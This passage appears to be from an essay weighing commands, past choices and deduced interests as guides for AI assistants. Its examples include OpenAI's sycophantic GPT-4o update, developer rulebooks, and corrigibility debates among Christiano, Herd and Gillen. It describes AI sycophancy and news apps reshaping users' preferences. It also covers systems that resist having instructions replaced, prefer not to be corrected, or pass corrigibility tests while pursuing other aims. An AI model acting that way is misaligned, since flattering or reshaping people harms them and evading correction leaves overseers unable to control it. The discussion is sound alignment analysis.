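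OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

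The tests before release also relied heavily on what users liked. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. It released the model because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

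The evidence from users' choices conflicted with a vague expert judgement about what would serve people well, and the company went with the choices. The feedback presumably recorded accurately how users felt about an answer when they pressed the button, but it didn't record what happened to anyone who quit a job because the model encouraged them to.

OpenAI's account is limited evidence because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, and the company gave only an early assessment of how they interacted. It also published no data on whether the update harmed users. Kirk and colleagues found flattery in models trained on people's ratings, which is clearer evidence for part of that account, but neither source includes data on whether people who prefer a flattering assistant end up worse off.

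One remedy OpenAI announced was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The change should help with advice that people soon regret, but less when someone is still happily consulting an assistant a year later because it always agrees with him.

### Systems that change what people prefer

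Long-term satisfaction has another weakness as a target, which is that a system can raise it by changing the person. Consider a news app that scores itself by the share of articles a reader finishes. At the start he finishes 60 per cent of political analysis and 50 per cent of celebrity gossip. If he reads only analysis for three months, his rate rises to 65 per cent. If he reads only gossip for three months, he develops a taste for it and finishes 80 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

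| What the app shows | First month | Average over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only analysis | 60% | 64% |
| Only gossip | 50% | 73% |

An app that looked one month ahead would show him analysis, which he prefers, but one that looked a year ahead would show him gossip until he preferred that. It would only need to forecast its own score accurately, with no notion of manipulation. At the end of the year, his choices would confirm that he likes gossip, as would his answers if the app asked him. The traveller who got used to nights in airport chairs also had her preferences changed, but by poverty rather than by the system that reads them.

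It is hard to say which preferences such a system should serve. If it had to satisfy only the preferences he started with, it could never introduce him to anything he would learn to love. If it may count the ones he ends up with, it has a reason to give him preferences that are easy to satisfy. It could aim for the preferences he would have developed without the app, but whatever he read instead would have changed him too.

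Consent partly solves this problem. A man who asks an assistant to help him enjoy running has approved the change in advance, while the reader never agreed to become a fan of gossip. Designers can also remove some of the incentive by training a system only on near-term results, but this brings back the problem of flattery. The two-selves model doesn't help because the posts in it never alter what the user values. The Twitter audit shows that tweets affect how people feel about their opponents right after reading, but not that a ranking changes its users over years.

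### One hidden objective

The channels can also provide evidence about the same thing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that a robot infer a single reward function by interpreting all kinds of human behaviour as choices that serve it. Some of these choices are implicit. A person who pushes a robot's arm away could have left it alone, so the push is evidence that they disliked where the arm was heading. Switching the robot off is the same kind of evidence.

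To use an input in this way, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each alternative would have led to. It can then apply the noisy-choice rule, just as it would to a choice between two tickets. This lets the robot combine commands, corrections and purchases in one calculation, and add new sources of information without a new theory.

The calculation can go badly wrong for the man with the phone, however. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether he cares more about sleep or more about scrolling. He is four times as likely to ask for help if he cares more about sleep, so his request raises the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of sleep. But habits are strong, so suppose he scrolls past midnight on 60 per cent of nights if he cares more about sleep and on 90 per cent if he cares more about scrolling. Each late night then multiplies those odds by two-thirds.

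After five late nights in a row, the probability that he cares more about sleep has fallen from 80 per cent to about 34 per cent. After thirty, it is roughly 1 in 48,000. He made one request but scrolls every night, so in this calculation the repeated scrolling far outweighs the request.

The mistake is to treat the thirty nights as separate pieces of evidence. If a single habit explains them all, together they are little more evidence than one night, and the probability is still about 73 per cent. An assistant could model the habit explicitly, as the program by Evans and colleagues did for temptation. But the model has to be accurate, because behaviour usually supplies far more data than speech.

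Even a perfect version of this calculation would assume that the person has one objective, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues describe a person with two. It would also treat his request only as evidence, ignoring the authority that commands also carry.

### Putting the channels in order

A designer can stop choices from outweighing commands by ranking the sources and consulting a lower one only when the higher ones leave a question open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which set out how the company wanted its models to behave, used such a ranking. Rules that nobody could override came first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally a set of guidelines. A user's history could override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction could override a default at the user's level.

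OpenAI has since replaced that version, but according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new one keeps essentially the same ranking. Under such a scheme, the assistant can use the man's thirty nights of scrolling to choose the wording of a reminder, but not as a reason to ignore his request for one.

A strict ranking is predictable, and users can learn how it works, but it ignores how strong each piece of evidence is. A hasty request for the "cheapest" option would override a hundred bookings with short waits. Interests are especially hard to rank. If they came first, the assistant would overrule him whenever his health was at stake, and if they came last, it would ignore them whenever he gave an order. Gabriel's suggestion that AI should not harm people's interests in effect splits them in two, ranking serious harm above commands and everyday advice below.

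Ranking the channels cannot resolve a conflict within one of them, such as between two commands. Suppose the man has now asked the assistant to block the app from eleven o'clock, but at one in the morning he tells it to lift the block. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later message supersedes an earlier one of equal authority, so the assistant should lift it. This rule is normally sensible, since people change their minds and would be frustrated by an assistant that kept following their old instructions. Here, though, it lets the man remove the block at a time when he had wanted it to restrain him.

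### What a question is worth

The agent can also ask. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what the agent would do without an answer. Suppose it has found another cheap flight for the traveller. Compared with the ordinary alternative, this flight would leave her the equivalent of $200 better off if she accepts the layover and $300 worse off if she doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she accepts it.

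Booking the cheap flight at once is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = $50 on average. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 0 = $140 on average, because the agent then books the cheap flight if she accepts the layover and the alternative if she doesn't. So the question is worth up to $90, which is the $300 loss it prevents multiplied by the 30 per cent chance of that loss.

| Chance she accepts the layover | Best action without asking | Worth without asking | Worth after asking | Value of the question |
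|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Cheap flight | $175 | $190 | $15 |
| 70% | Cheap flight | $50 | $140 | $90 |
| 60% | Either | $0 | $120 | $120 |
| 30% | Alternative | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| 5% | Alternative | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Asking the question is most useful at 60 per cent, where the agent has no reason to favour either flight. This is higher than 50 per cent, where the agent is least sure of her preference, because a wrong booking does more harm than a right one does good. A rule of asking only at 50 per cent would therefore be wrong.

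The $90 is an upper limit. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever option she prefers, asking is worth $117 and the question adds $67. The fare may go up while she thinks, and she may resent the interruption. Too many questions may also lead her to approve requests without reading them, as some users of Claude Code perhaps do. If the agent can cancel a mistaken booking for $20, acting at once is worth $134 and even a correct answer adds only $6. So agents should ask more before actions they can't undo. The 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. It tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate.

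It is hard to decide when to ask the man with the phone what he wants. At nine in the evening he says he wants to be asleep by eleven, but at one in the morning he says he wants ten more minutes. Both answers are honest, so the assistant more or less chooses the answer by choosing when to ask, and a designer who wanted high approval scores would have it ask at one.

### The developers' written rules

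Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec bear on these conflicts. OpenAI released a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions.

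| Issue | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals behind a request | Point out other bugs in a user's code, but don't necessarily fix them | Follow the letter and the spirit, and consider other evidence of what the person wants |
| Requests the user may regret | Voice concerns, then respect the user's decision about their own affairs | Raise what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect |
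| Well-being | Give weight to long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act, and attend to their circumstances |
| Questions | Ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but no more than necessary in simple tasks | Seek clarification as needed, or offer safer alternatives |

The two companies warn against the same two errors in nearly the same words. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid both reading requests too literally and assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. The new Model Spec, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, criticises models that follow instructions only literally or seek immediate approval, and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a model predicts that a user will regret sending an angry email, it may tell him so, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision he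 has already made.

They differ more in how they treat well-being. Anthropic's document asks Claude to weigh it in its own right. Askell and Carlsmith observe that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and they want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and can then rely on Claude for it indefinitely. That reliance might not be acceptable if the person has said he wants to improve his own skills.

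That test uses an informed preference to judge an interest. When it gives no answer, Askell and Carlsmith appeal to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, according to which flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. This avoids choosing a theory of well-being, and it works as long as that wisdom is consistent.

None of OpenAI's five values is called well-being. The closest are care and human agency, and agency concerns how people reach their decisions more than how well the decisions turn out. The Spec gives more guidance on past behaviour. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. By Mowshowitz's account,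 the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

Written rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between how models behave and their developers' published rules, and cites the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released that update.

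Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. The man at one in the morning is a hard case. Both documents would support reminding him of what he asked for at eleven and then, if he insists, lifting the block, because how he uses his phone at night is his decision. But suppose he had added, "and don't let me talk you out of it". If the assistant lifts the block, he can never use it to bind himself, which was the point of asking. If it refuses, it overrules a competent adult, though he had told it to, and his sister may be trying to reach him through the app from a hospital.

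He and the assistant could agree in advance on a compromise, for instance that the assistant will always lift the block, but only after ten minutes. In the two-selves model, a delay like this moves the decision from system 1, which responds only to what is on the screen, to system 2. If he still wants the app after ten minutes, the assistant has better evidence that he means it.

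## Which source is easiest to approximate

The ten-minute delay suits the man with the phone because he is there to object, and a wrong guess wastes only ten minutes of his time. A sailor whose savings are managed by an agent while she is at sea isn't there to object, and a wrong guess could do her more harm. No source is easiest for both jobs, partly because "easy" has several meanings.

### Four meanings of "easy"

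Information can be easy to use because it is easy to obtain. The traveller types "book the cheapest flight" in a few seconds, and her old bookings take no extra effort from her, since she made them for her own reasons. Her blood pressure is harder to obtain, because someone has to measure it and she has to agree to share it.

Information that is easy to get is of limited use if no amount of it would settle the question. A target is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. The date she wants to fly is identifiable from what she says, because the agent can keep asking until the date is clear.

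It also matters whether anyone would notice a mistake in time to correct it. If the agent books a flight from the wrong Melbourne, she will probably see this in the confirmation email. If it overestimates how much she minds waiting, she may pay $60 too much on every trip for years.

Finally, a source is easier to rely on if a small error has only small effects when a capable system acts on it. An agent's model of a traveller might be accurate except that it leaves out transit visas. Suppose one itinerary in 200 looks like a great bargain but passes through a country that would turn her back. If the agent compares three itineraries, it has a 1.5 per cent chance of finding such a bargain. If it searches a thousand, the chance is over 99 per cent, and it will book the bargain because nothing else looks as good. The same gap in the model is therefore far more likely to leave her stranded when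 the agent searches more thoroughly.

Errors can also grow during inference. For example, a slightly wrong discount rate can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Even a small numerical error in the rewards can be serious because, as Skalse and Abate note, two reward functions can be numerically close and still very dissimilar. If the true rewards for two flights are 0.01 and 0 but the system has learned 0 and 0.01, each figure is off by only 0.01, yet the system will always choose the wrong flight.

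| Question | Commands | Choices | Knowledge bearing on interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it cheap to obtain? | Yes for one task, which takes a sentence; no for a full list of conditions | Yes where a record exists; no in situations the person has never faced | Partly: models already have general knowledge, but facts about health and money are private |
| Would more of it settle the answer? | Often, because a follow-up can address the exact point in doubt; not where the person has formed no intention | Not without assumptions about how the person makes mistakes | No: more facts improve the forecast but don't select a theory of well-being |
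| Can people notice and correct errors? | Usually, because they see the result and can give a new order; not if the agent broke an unstated condition out of sight | Wrong predictions show up quickly; wrong explanations of correct predictions don't | Rarely, because harm can be slow and have many causes |
| Does a small error stay small? | Usually, if the order covers one task and the person can stop it | Often in familiar settings; not reliably in new ones | Yes if the system only gives advice or prevents serious harm; perhaps not if it pursues the person's interests without limit |

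### The argument for commands

Commands do best on correction, and the leading argument for relying on them starts there. The alignment researcher Seth Herd defends them in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Herd asks whether developers should train such a system to follow instructions or to act on human values. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had supplied part of the reasoning in *Corrigibility* (2017). In Christiano's broad sense, a system is *corrigible* if it helps people find and fix their mistakes in building it, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. Together, the two make this case:

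1. Designers will get some things wrong about what people want.
2. A system that pursues fixed values will go on pursuing them even if they are the wrong ones.
3. A system that follows instructions will also obey an order to stop, to report honestly or to drop a mistaken reading of an earlier order.
4. It needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to lie to them.
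5. Even with a rough model, it can tell that people would like the model to improve, so it will help them improve it.
6. Therefore a system that follows instructions can start out roughly right and get better, while one that pursues values has to be right from the start.

A comment on *Model Integrity*, an essay on aligning AI with values, treats the second and third premises as enough to make following instructions vastly safer. Christiano calls the range of acceptable starting points a "broad basin of attraction" and compares developing such a system to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

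Herd compares instructions with human values, not with choices or one person's interests. The argument also applies to a system that acts on deduced interests, since such a system could keep a mistaken idea of what is good for someone. A system that learns from choices at least keeps revising its view. But Christiano argues that if its way of learning is slightly wrong, it may still work against the people who try to correct it.

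A difficulty with the third premise is that a system can't interpret instructions well without a model of the person's preferences. A commenter under Shah's essay interprets "follow the recipe" as an order to check that the ingredients provided are what they are supposed to be, then make tasty, edible food from them. In Shah's example, someone who asks for help protecting nature means that the helper should act now, do nothing drastic that conflicts with other things the person cares about, and defer to the person if they change their mind. On this view, commands seem easy only because the listener has already learned so much from other sources.

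Commands are not enough by themselves, as the objection shows, but an agent often needs only a small part of the model. To choose between the $900 and $1,050 tickets, it needs to know only whether avoiding an hour's wait is worth more or less than about $9.40 to the traveller, and she can tell it that.

Herd has become less confident that instruction-following is easy to achieve, but still thinks it is probably easier than full alignment with values. A system trained to complete its latest instruction, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that instruction, because it could then no longer complete it. Herd proposes attaching standing orders to every instruction. The system's first priority would be to shut down if told to, its second to stay open to new instructions, and its third to carry out the current one. Herd says this feels like a clumsy hack, but that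 developers might well try it. In Christiano's version, the system turns off because its overseer would prefer it to, so it doesn't need standing orders.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects to this conclusion. He thinks AI developers are in a similar position to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the builder has fixed the leaks and drag that show up on the lake, further tests there reveal nothing more, although the ship might still break up in a storm. Similarly, developers test AI systems that have learned little since training and control little, then use them in situations where they have learned more and control more. When developers train a model against some bad behaviour, they may remove the behaviour without removing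 its cause, and so lose the evidence that anything is wrong.

Gillen accepts that every fix helps a little, but considers this route to general intelligence almost certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining what could go wrong inside machines nobody had built, and admits that this could include too many far-fetched faults. The argument applies much less to a booking agent, which mostly works in conditions like those it was tested in.

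Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful that small errors will stay small. Carlsmith accepts that a very powerful system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals could destroy nearly everything people value. But to follow instructions safely, a system mainly has to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, and it might do so reliably even if its other motives are strange. Similarly, image classifiers are reliable enough to be useful, even though they can be fooled by some altered pictures that would not fool a person. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals in systems smarter than people.

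### The argument for choices

Supporters of choices can also appeal to correction, but here a failed prediction reveals the error, so nobody has to complain:

1. People leave records of their choices without doing any extra work.
2. A system can test its model of a person by predicting the next choice, and adjust the model when the prediction fails.
3. With enough data, it will therefore predict the person accurately.
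4. A system that predicts a person accurately knows what they want.

The first three premises are reasonable for behaviour that repeats. Christiano disputes the fourth in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

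The table already gives perfect predictions, so further testing can't improve them. If it shows that the traveller would book the trip with the nineteen-hour wait, a system meant to do better for her than she would herself has to decide whether that booking is a mistake. The table doesn't mark mistakes, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a preference for simple explanations won't reveal them either. Christiano therefore considers modelling human error the main part of the task, and doubts that a model of error is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary training doesn't produce a model of human error, because training for accurate prediction makes a system copy people's mistakes along with everything else.

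This is a serious problem for a system meant to outperform the person, but much less so for one meant to save them time. Christiano concedes that inference from behaviour works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. It probably wouldn't work for designing a city or running a company.

Some mistakes about human error are also harmless. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that adopts whichever objective makes the human's past orders most probable. It takes the same actions however careless it assumes the human to be, because a wrong assumption scales all its estimates without changing their order. A robot that averages over all the possible objectives does best when its model is right, but a wrong assumption about the human's carelessness can change its actions.

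### The argument for interests

Interests have the advantage that an agent can know something about them before it has met the person:

1. People largely agree about basic goods such as health, security and relationships.
2. Language models already have a great deal of general knowledge about what protects or damages these goods.
3. Serious damage to them is bad for a person on nearly any theory of well-being.
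4. Therefore a system can estimate a person's interests fairly well while knowing little about that person.

Deduced interests are harder to approximate for one individual than for people in general, because no easy measurement shows when a deduction about that individual is wrong. The agent earlier gave the second traveller, who books the nineteen-hour wait every month, a 75 per cent chance of a bad day after each night in the terminal. If the true figure for her is 25 per cent, a single good day is only weak evidence of it. Each good day triples the odds in favour of the lower figure, and each bad day divides them by three. Starting from even odds, the agent would need an average of six trips, or half a year, to reach 27 to 1, and she would have to report honestly after each trip.

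Long-term damage is much harder to check. Suppose the agent is trying to find out whether her habit raises her risk of a stroke over twenty years from 5 to 6 per cent or leaves it unchanged. Even if she had a stroke, the odds that the habit was raising her risk would go up by only a fifth. If she didn't, the agent would learn almost nothing.

Without such checks, the agent could also drift towards the model's own views without anyone noticing. A commenter on Herd's essay thinks language models understand human values well but have more trouble applying them consistently and resisting special pleading. If so, giving a model more general knowledge would not solve the problem.

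The objection does little to weaken a more modest conclusion. An agent can predict that a dangerous combination of drugs would hurt someone without knowing them well.

### Cheaper approximations and what they give up

An agent can act on its best guess most of the time and confirm only before steps it can't undo. Herd suggests a similar approach, called "do what I mean and check", for much more capable systems. If 4 of the 100 things an agent does in a month are irreversible, the person has only four questions to answer and may actually read them. These checks slow the agent somewhat, and they don't catch small errors that people could reverse but rarely bother to, such as an unwanted aisle seat on every flight. The agent also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file with no backup clearly is, but an agent might not realise that it can't take back a private email after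 forwarding it.

If the agent has no long record of choices, it can offer the person a few informative ones. Suppose avoiding an hour's wait is worth between $0 and $40 to the traveller. The agent shows her two tickets that would be equally good at $20 an hour, and her choice halves the range. The next pair would be equally good at $10 or $30, depending on her answer. After five choices the range is $1.25 wide, whereas the agent might learn very little from fifty old bookings if the better ticket was always obvious.

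The method is this fast because it assumes that she makes no mistakes. If she misreads the first pair, the agent discards the half of the range that contains the right answer and never returns to it. The agent could allow for errors by asking more questions. The method also measures only the features that its designer thought to vary, and she may choose less carefully between imaginary tickets than between tickets she has to pay for.

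A pooled model gives the agent a starting point for someone it doesn't know. Suppose travellers value an hour at $15 on average, and the agent gives that average the weight of ten bookings. If each booking this traveller makes herself implies a value of $5, the agent's estimate is about $13.30 after two bookings and $7.50 after thirty. It takes thirteen bookings to fall below $9.40, the point at which the agent would stop choosing the $1,050 ticket for her. Starting from the average helps most people, since much of the accuracy in the experiments came from knowledge of people in general. But it repeatedly leads to wrong choices for people with unusual preferences, some of whom may stop using the agent before it learns what they want.

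Finally, the agent can use interests only as a floor, as Gabriel suggests, and intervene when the risk of serious harm exceeds some limit. This requires little knowledge of the individual, but the agent gives up benefits above the floor, such as a good night's sleep. It can also miss harm that accumulates. Suppose the limit is a risk of 1 in 1,000 per booking, and each night in the terminal adds 1 in 50,000 to the second traveller's risk of a stroke. No single booking comes near the limit, but after twenty years of monthly bookings the added risk is about 1 in 208, nearly five times the limit. An agent that kept a running total would catch this, but it would need to follow her habits and health for years, which would make the floor much less simple to use.

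### How the ranking changes with the task

For a routine task, past choices are usually the easiest source. If a traveller flies to Sydney every month, the agent can book what she normally books, show it to her and cancel if she objects. Her record closely matches the task, she only wants the booking she would have made herself, and an error costs at most a cancellation fee. Commands come second because, although the agent needs one before it can spend her money, "book the usual" means little without the record. Her interests come last because they rarely change a routine booking and aren't worth the effort of investigating.

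The order changes if she asks the agent to handle all her travel for a year. Every new entry in the record then shows the agent's choice instead of hers. If the agent learned from those entries, it would treat its own guesses as evidence of what she wants. It could learn from her complaints instead, but she may not know what other tickets were available.

For a long delegation like this, commands are the easiest source to approximate, as long as she can keep giving them. A description of what she cares about covers more trips than an order to buy one ticket, and she can correct it at a monthly review. Herd and Christiano's argument is most convincing here, because the agent can start with a rough idea of her wishes and she can see the results. Interests move up to second place, ahead of her old choices, because the agent will face situations that neither her words nor her record cover, such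 as a disease outbreak at her destination.

Ranking the sources is harder for a system too capable to supervise closely, such as one that runs a company's research and makes thousands of decisions a day. Commands lose much of their advantage, because people can't correct errors they don't see. Choices are an even worse source, because the system will often face situations unlike any in the record, where errors in an inferred reward function can do the most damage, and because copying people would waste its abilities.

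Only orders to stop or report and a floor against serious harm remain usable, because a rough model of people is enough for them. Commands probably still rank first, because a floor doesn't specify what the system should work on. Shah advises against asking a system to pursue broad, long-term preferences unless people keep a way to say that they have changed their minds. A commenter under *Corrigibility* adds that a system searching many options tends to pick ones it has overrated. It should therefore judge each option by something close to the worst plausible estimate, and be more pessimistic the more options it has searched. Like inverse reward design, this pessimism would make it miss some real opportunities.

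Christiano and Gillen disagree about whether such a system would keep accepting correction. Christiano expects a smarter system to make fewer mistakes about what its overseer wants, so if today's systems understand people well enough to accept correction, their successors should too. Gillen worries that a system might come to prefer not being corrected, and would then be clever enough to pass any test of its willingness to be corrected. Both could be right, because a system could know what its overseer wants and still be trying to do something else.

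A perfectly obedient system would carry out the orders of a foolish or malicious person, which is a reason for the floor to also cover harm done to others. Herd counts this obedience among the biggest problems with following instructions, but thinks the most likely path to a good outcome is to use instruction-following systems to work out how to align later ones with human values. People would then have to judge a system's advice about values when they could no longer check most of its other work.
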